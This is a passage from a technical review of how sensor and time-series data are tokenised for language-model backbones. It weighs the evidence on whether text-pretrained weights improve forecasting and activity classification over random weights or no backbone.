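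Several designs combine small codebooks to capture more detail. *Hypnos* (2026), a model of sleep recordings, uses residual quantisation, in which one codebook approximates the patch, a second approximates what the first missed, and so on. *AnyMo* (2026), a model of body movement, uses product quantisation, which splits the vector into pieces and gives each piece its own codebook. With two codebooks of 128 entries each, either method can represent 16,384 combinations.

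Zhang and colleagues aimed to build one tokeniser for all fields. Their early tokens cover few readings, because little context is available, and later ones cover 16. One axis of the watch window would take 93 tokens instead of 1,000. They scale each series by its first values only, because scaling by the whole series would put information about later readings into early tokens and change past tokens whenever new data arrived.

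On GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, their model had an error of 0.851, where 1 is the error of repeating the last season. Chronos, an earlier model that bins each value separately, had an error of 0.876. The two models also differ in backbone and training data, so the tokeniser may not explain the whole difference. Chronos-2, which doesn't use discrete tokens, had an error of 0.698. Discrete tokens make it easier to reuse language-model machinery, but accurate forecasts don't require them.

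### How much information quantisation removes

*EMG Tokenization Preserves Movement Information at a Fraction of the Bitrate* (Sîmpetru, Olamazadeh and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss from quantising muscle activity recorded at 320 electrodes, 2,048 times a second. Every 20 milliseconds, a tokeniser replaced about 41 raw readings from each electrode with one of 1,024 codes. The researchers then trained the same decoders to predict hand position from the codebook vectors and, separately, from the features before quantisation.

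Averaged over decoders, quantising a hand-designed set of features changed the error by 0.01 millimetres, and quantising the output of a learned encoder raised it by 0.45 millimetres. Both changes are smaller than the error of the camera system that supplied the true positions, which was about 3 millimetres. These results come from nine people, each with a personal decoder tested within the same session.

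The choice of features for the tokens mattered more than the rounding. The hand-designed features included how each electrode's signal relates to its neighbours'. Using only each electrode's own power in several frequency bands raised the error by 2.5 millimetres, from about 11. This is a reason to be wary of processing a sensor's axes or electrodes separately just to make a tokeniser more general.

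Using tokens also cost little accuracy when the recordings changed. On finger movements three times as fast as those in training, the error rose from about 10 to 18 millimetres, but the tokens were 0.18 millimetres worse than the continuous features. On a public wrist dataset, the difference for 20 people absent from training was 0.02 millimetres. This second test was weak, however, because the decoder followed little of the movement and so had little accuracy to lose. Freezing the hand in its last predicted pose raised the error only from 28.0 to 29.7 millimetres.

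### Writing numbers as text

The simplest method is to write the readings as digits and pass them to the language model's own tokeniser. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026), a survey, lists an activity-recognition system that converts motion data to text. This method keeps the original input layer and works without any training on signals. It also lets users add facts in words, such as the sensor's position and units.

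Writing a high-rate sensor's readings as text takes too many tokens, and *AnyMo* calls feeding raw motion streams into a language model inefficient. At four tokens per reading, a ten-second window takes 12,000 tokens and a minute takes 72,000. Printing fewer digits or averaging neighbouring readings shortens the text but removes the fast changes that may distinguish two activities. Digits also represent closeness badly, since 0.99 and 1.00 are close in value but differ in every digit. The team could write summary statistics instead, but the backbone would then receive only a few hand-picked features, not the signal.

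### When the choice of bins decides whether pretraining helps

Roger, Legate and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains*, tested how the tokeniser and the starting weights interact. They trained Qwen3, a text model with 600 million parameters, on the GIFT-Eval pretraining collection, starting from either its text weights or random ones. They tuned the training settings separately for each configuration and compared three schemes:

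- **Mean scaling with uniform bins** divides by the average absolute value and uses bins of equal width, as Chronos does.
- **Mean scaling with normal bins** uses the same scaling but makes the bins narrower near zero, following a bell curve.
- **Normal scaling with uniform bins** subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and uses equal bins, as in the worked example.

Their error measure, MASE, divides the forecast's average error by that of a naive one-step forecast, so lower is better.

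| Vocabulary | Scaling and bins | Pretrained | Random | Gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | Mean, normal | 2.554 | 2.853 | 0.299 |
| 4,096 | Mean, uniform | 2.473 | 2.705 | 0.232 |
| 4,096 | Normal, uniform | 2.594 | 2.639 | 0.045 |
| 1,024 | Mean, normal | 2.519 | 2.473 | −0.046 |
| 1,024 | Mean, uniform | 3.147 | 3.440 | 0.293 |
| 1,024 | Normal, uniform | 2.389 | 2.481 | 0.092 |
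| 512 | Mean, normal | 2.813 | 2.606 | −0.207 |
| 512 | Mean, uniform | 4.868 | 5.226 | 0.358 |
| 512 | Normal, uniform | 2.342 | 2.557 | 0.215 |

The pretrained model has lower error than the randomly initialized one in seven of the nine comparisons. Roger and colleagues write that pretrained models consistently achieve lower or comparable error, but the random model does better with mean scaling and normal bins at both 1,024 and 512 tokens. At 512 tokens, its lead is about as large as the gain from pretraining that they call decisive with normal scaling and uniform bins. Researchers who tested only mean scaling and normal bins at 512 tokens would have concluded that text weights do harm.

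The choice of tokeniser affected the error more than pretraining did. At 512 tokens, the pretrained model's error ranges from 2.342 to 4.868 across tokenisers, while pretraining never lowers the error by more than 0.358. With the best tokeniser for each, the error is 2.342 with text weights and 2.473 with random ones, a gain of about 5 percent. The average gain from text weights is 0.19 at 4,096 tokens, 0.11 at 1,024 and 0.12 at 512, so the table does not show that they help more when the vocabulary is small. Roger and colleagues report one score per configuration, without a spread over random seeds, so the smallest differences may be noise.

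Choosing the tokeniser with the lowest training loss would have been a mistake. At 512 tokens, mean scaling with uniform bins had the lowest loss of the three schemes (1.315 with text weights) but by far the highest forecasting error. When most readings fall into a few wide bins, the right bin is easy to predict but gives only a rough value for the reading. Losses are comparable only between models that predict the same set of tokens.

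Roger and colleagues also calculated the error of a perfect predictor, which always picks the correct bin, to separate the tokeniser's limits from the model's. At 1,024 tokens, the real models with either of the other two schemes had lower errors than this perfect predictor had with mean scaling and uniform bins, so no amount of pretraining could have made up for that choice of bins.

Their explanation, that using the bins evenly improves accuracy, has much weaker support. It rests on rank correlations between a measure of bin use and MASE, an error score. Each correlation is calculated from three points, one per scheme. Three points fall into perfect rising or falling order one time in three by chance, yet the paper prints a p-value of 0.0 for such cases. The sign of the correlations is also a problem. The paper treats a higher value of its measure as more even use, so a positive correlation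 with MASE would mean that more even use goes with larger errors.

### Single values, lagged values or bins

Riachi and colleagues compared three inputs for the 220-million-parameter version of T5, a text model. The first gave each token a single reading, passed through a learned projection. The second added earlier readings at fixed delays to each token, such as the reading from the same hour on the previous day. The third sorted readings into 4,096 uniform bins. All the models predicted the same kind of output, so their validation losses are comparable.

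Binned values with text-pretrained weights reached the lowest loss and trained most smoothly, while lagged values had the highest loss even though they carry more information. Before any training on time series, text-pretrained weights gave a higher loss than random weights for single and lagged values. After about a million time-series tokens, they gave a lower loss than random weights for all three inputs (bins, single values and lagged values).

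Riachi and colleagues suggest that bins suit language models because they turn forecasting into a choice among tokens. Bins may also have done better because of how the team initialised the input layers. Each of the 4,096 bins started with a different word embedding from the language model, while the projections for single and lagged values started from copies of the average word embedding. A token of several lagged values therefore initially reaches the backbone as their sum, and the network can't distinguish this hour's reading from yesterday's until training makes the copies differ. The experiment thus compares tokenisers together with their initial embeddings, and better initial embeddings for the projections might narrow the gap.

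Few of the 2026 studies of learned tokenisers compare starting weights. Zhang and colleagues trained their backbone from scratch, and Ray and colleagues kept a language model frozen. Sîmpetru and colleagues did make the comparison, feeding their codebook vectors through a trained adapter into a frozen Qwen3 with either text-pretrained or random weights. The text-pretrained weights gave lower error than the random ones, but removing the backbone lowered it further, so the language model added computation without reducing error on this task.

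### What to check first

Before using a backbone, the team should tokenise its own recordings, turn the tokens back into signals, and train the same small classifier once on the originals and once on the restored versions. If accuracy falls on the restored signals, the tokeniser has removed something that the task needs, and a larger or better-pretrained network can't recover it. Patches have no decoding step, so the team should instead compare the classifier on raw and rescaled readings, since scaling may have removed information about intensity or posture.

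This test has to include the new watch and people whose recordings were not used to fit the scaling statistics or the codebook. The share of clipped readings, the reconstruction error and the mix of codes should be similar on both watches. If the error doubles on the new one, the codebook is specific to the old device, and a poor result could be mistaken for a failure of the pretrained weights. Once the tokeniser passes, the team can compare text-pretrained weights with random ones, and it should repeat that comparison with a second scaling or binning scheme before drawing a conclusion about pretraining.

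## Text-pretrained backbones on familiar kinds of data

Most published tests of text-pretrained weights on time series use the same few forecasting datasets, with training and test data taken from different parts of each one. Researchers might train a model on 60 percent of the readings from a group of electricity transformers, choose its settings using another 20 percent, and test its forecasts on the remaining 20 percent. Such a test provides little evidence about performance on a new device or in a new field, but it should be the easiest way to measure what text weights contribute. Researchers have still drawn opposite conclusions from it.

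### The first claims

Later work followed the design of two forecasting methods from 2023, GPT4TS (also known as One-Fits-All) and Time-LLM. GPT4TS cuts a series into patches, feeds them to GPT-2 through a linear input layer and turns GPT-2's output into a forecast with a linear output layer. It trains those two layers, the layer normalisation and the position embeddings, and freezes the rest of GPT-2. Time-LLM freezes a much larger text model, LLaMA. Its input layer uses attention to relate each patch to a compressed set of word embeddings, and LLaMA also receives a written description of the dataset and summary statistics. The reported errors of both methods were close to or below those of specialised forecasters.

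Tests of text-pretrained weights against random ones gave conflicting results. *UniTime* (2023) describes a forecaster built on GPT-2 that reads written instructions along with the series. It did worse on every dataset when it started from random weights. The paper attributes this to the text weights' role in processing the instructions, so the result may not extend to a model that receives only numbers. The model in *Chronos* (2024) receives only binned readings, and starting from T5's text weights did not improve it. At every model size, the training loss with text weights either overlapped the loss with random weights or was slightly higher.

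### Removing the backbone

In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues re-ran GPT4TS, Time-LLM and CALF, a method that adapts GPT-2 with LoRA, on 13 datasets. Eight were the field's standard benchmarks, covering electricity transformers, power use, road traffic, weather and flu. The other five covered exchange rates, Covid deaths, taxi rides, cash withdrawals and economic indices. The team also tested three variants of each method, with the text model removed, replaced by one attention layer, or replaced by one transformer block. They scored each version by mean absolute error and mean squared error, averaged over several forecast lengths, which gives 26 comparisons per method.

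| Method | Text model | At least one replacement beat the text model | No backbone against text model: better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | LLaMA | 26 of 26 | 16 / 9 / 1 |
| CALF | GPT-2 | 22 of 26 | 18 / 7 / 1 |
| GPT4TS | GPT-2 | 19 of 26 | 13 / 11 / 2 |

The counts in the last column use the paper's rounded averages. The third column exaggerates the case against the text models because it compares each one with the best of three replacements. If all four versions were equally good, a replacement would be best in about three-quarters of the 26 comparisons, or 19.5. The result for GPT4TS is therefore what chance would produce, and its direct comparison with the version that has no backbone is close to even. The results for Time-LLM and CALF are harder to attribute to chance.

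The Time-LLM result has a different weakness, which is that Tan and colleagues' re-run had a higher squared error than the original paper reported on all eight standard datasets. With the original figures, Time-LLM would beat all three replacements on six of the eight. That comparison isn't fair either, since the replacements might also have improved with the original researchers' settings and hardware. A second group also failed to match Time-LLM's published errors, so the original figures are doubtful evidence for text weights.

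The replacements have a clearer advantage in speed. Training Time-LLM on the weather data took 3,003 minutes, compared with about two minutes for its replacements, and each forecast took 28 times as long. A text backbone that forecasts no better than a single attention layer is therefore a poor choice for a watch.

Pretraining usually helps most when data are scarce, so Tan and colleagues also trained on 10 percent of each dataset. Time-LLM did about as well with its text model as without it, while CALF had lower error without its text model in 12 of 14 cases. They also shuffled the input readings, since a model that makes better use of their order should lose more accuracy when that order is removed. On an electricity-transformer dataset, shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 52 percent with the text model and 56 percent without it. On the flu data, it raised error by 99 percent with the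 text model and 77 percent without it. Because the two datasets gave opposite results, this test shows little about whether the text model helps Time-LLM use the order of the readings.

### Text weights against random weights

Tan and colleagues directly compared text weights with random ones only for CALF, on the eight standard datasets. CALF had the lower error in seven of 16 comparisons when it used text weights and LoRA, and in the other nine when it was trained from scratch with random weights. These versions differ in more than their starting weights, because LoRA trains only small additions to the network, while training from scratch changes the network itself. When the team froze the network in both versions, text weights gave the lower error in 14 of the 16 comparisons, though by about 3 percent at most. Text weights seem to provide something that random ones don't, but training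 the network on the signal makes up for the difference.

In *Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis*, Zheng, Yue and colleagues tested the same three methods and a fourth, S2IP, on forecasting, gap filling, anomaly detection and classification. Their random-weight control, which trained only the layer normalisation, did at least as well as the text-pretrained weights on most tasks.

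| Task | Comparisons | Text weights better | Random weights better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, 8 datasets | 32 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| Filling gaps, 6 datasets | 24 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Anomaly detection, 5 datasets | 20 | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| Classification, mean of 10 datasets | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

These counts use squared error for the first two tasks, F1 for anomaly detection and accuracy for classification. The four methods share their datasets, so the 80 comparisons carry less information than 80 independent ones would. The paper also states that random weights beat Time-LLM's text weights on every forecasting dataset, but in squared error they did so on five of eight.

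In forecasting, the largest gains from text weights over random weights come from GPT4TS on electricity transformer data. On one hourly dataset, its error was 0.433 with text weights, 15 percent lower than the 0.508 with random weights. With no backbone, the error was 0.431. The text weights therefore avoided the harm done by a nearly frozen random backbone but did not improve on having no backbone.

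For the watch team, the classification results matter most.

| Method | Accuracy, text weights | Accuracy, random weights | Accuracy, no backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4TS | 71.82 | 72.21 | 72.18 |
| CALF | 69.78 | 69.46 | 69.17 |
| S2IP | 68.96 | 68.73 | 69.15 |
| Time-LLM | 37.68 | 37.38 | 40.83 |

Text and random weights never differ by more than 0.4 points. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* found a mean gain of 2.58 points for frozen signal-pretrained weights over random ones on datasets from the same public archive, and called that modest. Three of the four methods were designed for forecasting and had to be adapted for classification, which probably explains Time-LLM's very low scores. But GPT4TS was also designed for classification, and its results give no reason to expect a gain from text weights.

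### Whether small datasets can test a backbone

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability*, argue that none of these benchmarks can settle the question. They compared three versions of a 12-layer GPT-2, one with its text weights, one with weights pretrained on a large collection of time series, and one with weights set so that the layers passed their input through almost unchanged. They froze all three backbones and trained new input and output layers on each small public dataset. The three models scored about the same.

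If a test cannot distinguish a backbone pretrained on time series from one that does almost nothing, it cannot measure the value of text weights either. The input and output layers had learned each dataset well enough by themselves. This problem equally weakens Tan and colleagues' conclusion and the evidence for the gains reported in 2023. It matters less to a practitioner whose own dataset is small, since a backbone that makes no measurable difference there isn't worth running.

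The same layers can distort zero-shot tests. Zhang and colleagues froze the backbone, trained the input and output layers on one dataset, and tested the model on ETTh1, which holds hourly transformer readings. The squared error was 0.362 after training on ETTh1 itself and 0.368 after training on household and business electricity use, which resembles ETTh1. It rose to 0.714 after training on weather data and 1.079 after training on exchange rates. A zero-shot score obtained this way depends heavily on how similar the two datasets are.

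### Training on 100 million samples

To reduce this effect, Zhang and colleagues trained on about 100 million samples from an open collection covering energy, health, nature and other fields, and left the test datasets out. They compared three models with the same GPT-2 architecture:

- **Text backbone:** GPT-2's text weights stay frozen, and only the input and output layers train on the 100 million samples.
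- **Retrained backbone:** the input and output layers come from the text-backbone model and stay frozen, while the backbone starts from random weights and trains on the samples.
- **Fully retrained model:** every weight starts at random and trains on the samples.

Each model took 672 past values, split into seven patches of 96, and forecast the next 96. The team first tested all three models on seven datasets without further training. It then fine-tuned each model on 10 percent of the target dataset's training data, adjusting either the backbone or the input and output layers. The table gives squared errors as "zero-shot → after fine-tuning", using whichever kind of fine-tuning gave the lower error. The pass-through column is the zero-shot error of a backbone that leaves its input almost unchanged. ETTh1 and ETTh2 contain hourly readings from electrical transformers, and ETTm1 and ETTm2 contain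 readings taken every 15 minutes.

| Test dataset | Pass-through | Text backbone | Retrained backbone | Fully retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.802 | 0.476 → 0.435 | 0.427 → 0.408 | 0.417 → 0.405 |
| ETTh2 | 0.381 | 0.273 → 0.264 | 0.291 → 0.269 | 0.269 → 0.258 |
| ETTm1 | 0.745 | 0.542 → 0.428 | 0.419 → 0.388 | 0.434 → 0.399 |
| ETTm2 | 0.323 | 0.209 → 0.198 | 0.220 → 0.196 | 0.199 → 0.185 |
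| Traffic | 1.508 | 0.639 → 0.492 | 0.577 → 0.461 | 0.508 → 0.457 |
| Electricity | 0.921 | 0.263 → 0.178 | 0.232 → 0.168 | 0.198 → 0.154 |
| Exchange rate | 0.553 | 0.131 → 0.109 | 0.128 → 0.098 | 0.119 → 0.089 |

Once the input and output layers could no longer specialise in one dataset, the text backbone did far better than the pass-through one, so layers trained only on text are evidently useful for time series. The backbone retrained on time series did better still. It beat the text backbone on five of the seven datasets zero-shot and on six after fine-tuning, even though its input and output layers had been fitted to the text weights. The fully retrained model had the lowest error on six of the seven in both tests. Zhang and colleagues repeated the zero-shot comparison with three shorter patch lengths and found a similar ranking.

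They also write that the text-backbone model improved little with fine-tuning, but in their results its error on electricity fell by about a third, a larger proportional improvement than either of the other models made.

The table compares a frozen text backbone with trained ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights. To test that effect, Zhang and colleagues trained the backbone again on the same 100 million samples, starting from the text weights instead of random ones. The zero-shot errors differed by at most 0.013, and the random start had the lower error on five of seven datasets. With that much signal data, the text weights no longer gave any advantage.

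The team also estimated how much signal data the frozen text backbone could replace. A randomly initialised backbone needed between 15 and 50 million samples, depending on the dataset, to reach the same zero-shot error. Zhang and colleagues call this a relatively small amount. It is small for a group that pretrains forecasting models, but 15 million of the watch team's ten-second windows would take almost five years of continuous recording. The estimate is for forecasting and may not hold for activity labels.

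The text backbone beat the retrained one only on ETTh2 and ETTm2, which the paper describes as noisy and subject to large shifts. A model with a single linear layer in place of the transformer beat both on these datasets. Zhang and colleagues infer that models with less capacity rely more on recent values, which is safer when older patterns stop holding. To test this, they added an artificial trend to the electricity data. With a weak trend, the text backbone's error was 0.267 and the fully retrained model's was 0.205. With the strongest trend, the errors were 0.368 and 0.428. The linear model's results suggest that any sufficiently simple forecaster would have been similarly robust, even without text pretraining. The test included no simple forecaster trained from scratch, so it can't separate the effect of text pretraining from that of simplicity.

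### Why text knowledge may not reach the signal

Many of these methods assume that a text model can apply what it knows if the signal's embeddings resemble word embeddings. Zheng and colleagues express this with an inequality:

$$\left| \mathbb{E}[f(s)] - \mathbb{E}[f(t^{*})] \right| \le K \, W_1(s, t^{*})$$

Here f is the text model, s stands for text inputs, and t* is the signal after the input layer translates it. K limits how quickly the model's output can change with its input. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance the points of one collection must move to match the other. If W₁ is small, the model's average output on signals is close to its average output on text. The inequality does not guarantee an accurate forecast, because outputs can resemble those the model produces on text and still be useless for predicting an electrical transformer's temperature.

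Zheng and colleagues found that existing methods did not achieve even this resemblance between signal and word embeddings. Suppose two word embeddings are the single numbers −2 and 2, and two signal embeddings are 9.9 and 10.1. Subtracting 10 from the signal embeddings gives −0.1 and 0.1. The two pairs now have the same centre, but each signal embedding is still 1.9 away from the nearest word embedding. The researchers call this pseudo-alignment. In their two-dimensional plots, GPT4TS moved the centre of the signal embeddings onto that of the word embeddings but left the two sets otherwise distinct. The signal embeddings also kept much the same structure whether the backbone had text-pretrained or random weights. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can make plots misleading, so this evidence for the mechanism is only suggestive.

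To fix this, Zheng and colleagues added two small trainable networks that blend signal tokens with selected word embeddings before the backbone. Across four methods and two datasets, average squared error fell in six of eight cases, rose in one and stayed the same in one. They did not test the blending networks with a random backbone, so the extra trainable layers may explain the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption more directly by making the signal tokens resemble word tokens. They added Time-LLM's attention step to their text-backbone model, so that each patch became a mixture of 1,000 vocabulary items, and trained on the same 100 million samples. The signal tokens then fell inside the region that GPT-2's vocabulary occupies, but zero-shot error rose on all seven datasets. On ETTh1 it rose from 0.476 to 0.782, close to the pass-through model's 0.802. Replacing each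 patch with its most similar vocabulary token was slightly worse still, and the resulting sequences read as gibberish. Either step may have discarded numerical detail before the backbone received it, so the experiment rules out these two ways of aligning signals with words, but perhaps not every way.

### Whether training from scratch catches up

The main evidence for a lasting advantage from text pretraining comes from Riachi and colleagues. They trained T5 models with 60, 220 and 770 million weights on a large collection of time series, using three random seeds. At every size, the text-pretrained models still had lower validation loss than the randomly initialised ones at the end of training. Larger text-pretrained models had lower loss than smaller ones, especially early in training, while larger randomly initialised models did no better than smaller ones.

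Text models that were better at language tasks did not transfer better to time series. Riachi and colleagues also started from Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained further to follow written instructions, which does better on language tasks. Its loss was higher than that of a randomly initialized model for the first 6 million time-series tokens and lower after that, but it stayed above ordinary T5's throughout. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that frozen text models of 1.8 and 8 billion weights did no better overall than GPT-2. A team that wants to try text weights should probably start with a plain pretrained model, and has little reason to use a large one.

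The lasting gap conflicts with the result in *Chronos*, although both studies started with weights from the T5 family and fed the model binned readings. The studies used different training data, and *Chronos* plots training loss, whereas Riachi and colleagues report validation loss. Text weights could lower validation loss without changing training loss if they helped the network generalise, but neither study tested this.

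A from-scratch model may catch up if it is trained for longer. The loss of the randomly initialised T5 models had levelled off, but a flat stretch in one training run is weak evidence about a longer run or a different learning-rate schedule. Roger and colleagues trained Qwen3 for 4,096 steps of 128 windows each, or about 524,000 windows. At step 128 the text-pretrained models were far ahead. According to the paper's appendix, the text-pretrained and randomly initialised models had reached similar errors under all four training methods by step 4,096, and they conclude that randomly initialised models eventually become competitive. This is inconsistent with the main text, which reports a lower error for the text-pretrained models, and the experiments used only one random seed. Zhang and colleagues found that the starting weights barely mattered after 100 million samples, which supports the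 appendix.

Tuning could also account for part of the gap. Riachi and colleagues swept training settings only for the 220-million-weight model with binned readings, not for the 770-million-weight model, though a large network starting from random weights may well need its own settings. Within the sweep, they compared the average loss from each starting point and how often each did better. Showing that random weights cannot catch up would require comparing the best run from random weights with the best run from text weights.

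The gain may also come from the text-pretrained network having seen more data in total, and Riachi and colleagues left a control for this to future work. One such control would pretrain a third network on an equal number of tokens of artificial, non-language sequences. If that network did as well as T5, the gain would come from extra training and not from anything specific to text.

Whether random weights catch up after half a million windows may not matter much for a small project. The watch team has 3,000 labelled windows and would have to go through them about 175 times to match the 4,096 steps that Roger and colleagues ran. A large network trained from scratch would probably have memorised the volunteers' data long before then. With so few windows, text weights may well beat random weights in the same large network, but the resulting model would also have to beat a small network or a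 linear model, and text-based forecasters often failed to do that on familiar data.

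## Text-pretrained backbones on unseen domains

On familiar data, a randomly initialized network often catches up with a text-pretrained one after enough training on signals. Pretraining could still matter on data from a new source, because initial weights can affect predictions on inputs the training set did not cover. Qiu and colleagues tested this by training forecasters on 55 datasets and measuring their errors on seven others.

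### How the test connects signals to a text model

The 62 datasets contain more than 8 billion readings from ten fields, including energy, transport, healthcare and economics. Ten of the 55 training datasets also have a held-out portion for in-distribution testing. The backbone is GPT-2 with all its layers. It receives 512 past values from one channel, rescaled and cut into patches of 32. The model then forecasts the next 96, 192, 336 or 720 values. The backbone also receives a text prompt that describes the dataset and gives the minimum, maximum and median of the input window.

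Qiu and colleagues compared two ways of bringing signals and text together. Pre-alignment makes the signal resemble text before it enters the backbone. The researchers condense GPT-2's vocabulary into a small set of representative word vectors d₁, d₂ and so on, and an attention step replaces each patch with a weighted mix of them. Leaving out the learned matrices that attention also applies, patch i becomes

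$$\tilde{x}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, d_j$$

The weight a_ij increases with how well patch i matches word vector j, and each patch's weights sum to one. Half a second of arm swing would therefore reach the frozen backbone as a weighted average of word vectors.

Post-alignment omits this step. The patches enter the backbone through an ordinary input layer, next to the prompt, and training updates the backbone's weights. Any matching of signal and text has to develop inside the network.

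The experiments compare three versions of each method, trained with text weights, with random weights and with no backbone. The random backbone is frozen in pre-alignment but trained in post-alignment, so the post-alignment comparison is the fairer test of text weights.

### Errors on the seven unseen datasets

The table gives squared errors averaged over the four forecast lengths. The datasets cover renewable energy (Wind and Solar), air quality in a Beijing district (AQShunyi), sap flow in plants (CzenLan and ZafNoo), the stock market (NASDAQ), and road traffic (PEMS).

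| Dataset | Post: text | Post: random, trained | Post: no backbone | Pre: text, frozen | Pre: random, frozen | Pre: no backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.963 | 1.324 | 1.564 | 1.015 | 1.655 | 1.447 |
| Solar | 0.274 | 0.297 | 0.311 | 0.228 | 0.293 | 0.287 |
| AQShunyi | 0.688 | 0.706 | 0.717 | 0.612 | 0.679 | 0.638 |
| CzenLan | 0.288 | 0.301 | 0.337 | 0.274 | 0.342 | 0.311 |
| ZafNoo | 0.583 | 0.574 | 0.622 | 0.547 | 0.548 | 0.512 |
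| NASDAQ | 0.749 | 0.793 | 1.023 | 0.735 | 1.955 | 1.854 |
| PEMS | 0.291 | 0.266 | 0.281 | 0.256 | 0.270 | 0.275 |
| Mean | 0.548 | 0.609 | 0.694 | 0.524 | 0.820 | 0.761 |

In post-alignment, text weights had lower error than random weights on five of the seven datasets and higher error on ZafNoo and PEMS. Under a sign test, which assumes each starting point is equally likely to win on each dataset, the probability of text weights winning at least five times is 29/128, or about 0.23. Six wins would still give 0.06. Text weights also won on seven of the ten familiar datasets, and 12 or more wins out of 17 would happen by chance about 7 percent of the time. That calculation treats the 17 datasets as independent, but some contain the same kind of data or even the same recordings at different intervals.

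Average squared error was 10 percent lower with text weights than with random ones, but only about 2 percent lower when Wind is excluded. On Wind, text weights cut squared error by 27 percent but absolute error by only 4 percent. Squared error penalises large misses heavily, so the gain there probably comes from avoiding a few very bad forecasts.

On the ten familiar datasets, text weights also lowered average squared error by 10 percent. Their advantage over a trained random backbone was therefore the same on familiar and new sources, although Qiu and colleagues describe the cross-domain gains as especially large. Part of the advantage may come from faster training, since every version used the same learning rate and schedule, and Roger and colleagues found that randomly initialised forecasters need several times as many steps to reach a similar error. The experiment used a single random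 seed, so it does not show how much the scores vary between runs.

The evidence that the architecture helps is stronger than the evidence that text pretraining helps. A randomly initialized backbone trained on signals beat the version with no backbone on all seven unseen datasets, which would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

In pre-alignment, text weights had lower squared error than random ones on all seven datasets, but this is a weaker test because a frozen random backbone scrambles its input. The random backbone did worse than no backbone on six of the seven. On ZafNoo, the squared errors were nearly equal (0.547 for text weights and 0.548 for random ones), and the random backbone had lower absolute error.

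Removing the backbone is a more demanding control. The frozen text backbone did better than this control on six of the seven unseen datasets and 7 percent worse on ZafNoo. Its average error was 31 percent lower than the control's on the unseen datasets but only 4 percent lower on the familiar ones, so its advantage over this control did grow. Much of the growth comes from NASDAQ and Wind, and the gain on the other five datasets is 5 percent. The NASDAQ result also rests on very little data. The series has 1,244 time steps, and a 512-step input with a 720-step forecast takes up 1,232 of them, which leaves at most 13 starting points with nearly identical forecast windows.

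The losses on ZafNoo and PEMS have no single explanation. PEMS measures road occupancy, as does the Traffic dataset in the training collection, so a network trained from random weights may already have learned what it needed. ZafNoo measures sap flow, but so does CzenLan, where text weights helped under both methods, so the domain alone doesn't explain the loss on ZafNoo.

Qiu and colleagues also compared their pre-alignment model with three signal-pretrained models, and their model had the lowest error on five of the seven datasets. One of the three was the original Chronos, which had a much higher error than its successor on a later benchmark.

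### Whether stronger drift makes text weights more useful

Qiu and colleagues attribute the uneven results to how much each series changes over time. To compute their shift score, they choose evenly spaced levels between a series' lowest and highest values. For each level, they take the median of the times when the series is above it. They rescale these medians to run from 0 to 1, and the score is the median of the rescaled values.

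Six of the ten familiar datasets have high scores, and the frozen text backbone did better than using no backbone on exactly those six. If scores and wins were unrelated, the chance of all six wins falling on those datasets would be 1 in 210. However, Qiu and colleagues give no threshold for a high score, so they may have decided which scores count as high after seeing the results.

The score is also flawed because rescaling removes the size of the drift. Suppose the median times for three levels are 499, 500 and 501 in one series, and 300, 500 and 700 in another. Both sets become 0, 0.5 and 1, so both series score 0.5, although the second drifts far more.

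More importantly, the score describes change within one series, whereas the watch team needs to know how far a new device's recordings differ from the old device's. The score is also less closely related to the benefit of text weights on the unseen datasets. Qiu and colleagues note that NASDAQ has an exceptionally high score, but in post-alignment, text weights reduced its error by only 6 percent, compared with 27 percent on Wind.

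They also ran a controlled test with artificial data. For each property, they generated 100 series of 20,000 values and trained models to forecast 192 steps from 512. To create shift, they gradually changed the phase, amplitude and noise of an oscillating signal. As the changes grew stronger, all the models made larger errors and the text-pretrained one gained an advantage. In another set, the series switched between patterns according to increasingly complex rules, and a trainable backbone helped even with random weights.

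Text-pretrained weights gave no clear advantage when the mean and scale of a series changed over time, probably because the models rescale every input window, which removes most of this form of drift before the signal reaches the backbone. The training and test portions of the artificial series came from the same generator, so these experiments test adaptation to drift rather than transfer to a new source.

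In the final experiment, a small trainable router sent each patch either through the backbone or around it. On the unseen datasets in pre-alignment, it sent 73 percent of patches through a text-pretrained backbone and 20 percent through a frozen random one. In post-alignment, where the random backbone could train, the shares were 77 and 70 percent, so heavy use of the backbone is weak evidence for the value of text-pretrained weights.

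Qiu and colleagues conclude that the router tends to send patches down the path with the lower forecasting error. On ZafNoo, however, the router in pre-alignment sent 78 percent of patches through the text backbone, even though the version without a backbone forecast better. The router had learned how to route patches on other datasets, and that routing did not suit ZafNoo.

### Text prompts as an alternative explanation

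The prompts may account for much of the benefit. Removing them raised average squared error only slightly on familiar datasets, from 0.471 to 0.488 in pre-alignment and from 0.491 to 0.511 in post-alignment, but much more on unseen datasets.

| Version, tested on the seven unseen datasets | Pre-alignment | Post-alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Text weights, with prompts | 0.524 | 0.548 |
| Text weights, without prompts | 0.673 | 0.626 |
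| Random weights, with prompts | 0.820 (frozen) | 0.609 (trained) |
| No backbone | 0.761 | 0.694 |

In post-alignment, the prompts lowered the text-pretrained model's error by 0.078, more than the 0.061 gap between text and random weights. Without prompts, the text-pretrained model did worse than a random backbone with them. Testing a random backbone without prompts would settle whether text weights help on their own. If its error were also about 0.63, the same as the text-pretrained model's without prompts, text weights would be helping only by making the prompts usable.

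The prompts could help in two ways. First, they contain numbers that the rescaled signal lacks. Solar power, for example, never falls below zero, and rescaling hides where zero lies, but a prompt that states the minimum as 0 can reveal it. Second, they contain words that suggest a pattern. The Solar prompt mentions solar power production at 10-minute intervals, which implies a daily cycle of 144 steps. A backbone trained from random weights has learned words only from the prompts of its 55 training datasets, so it may be unable to use a description containing new ones.

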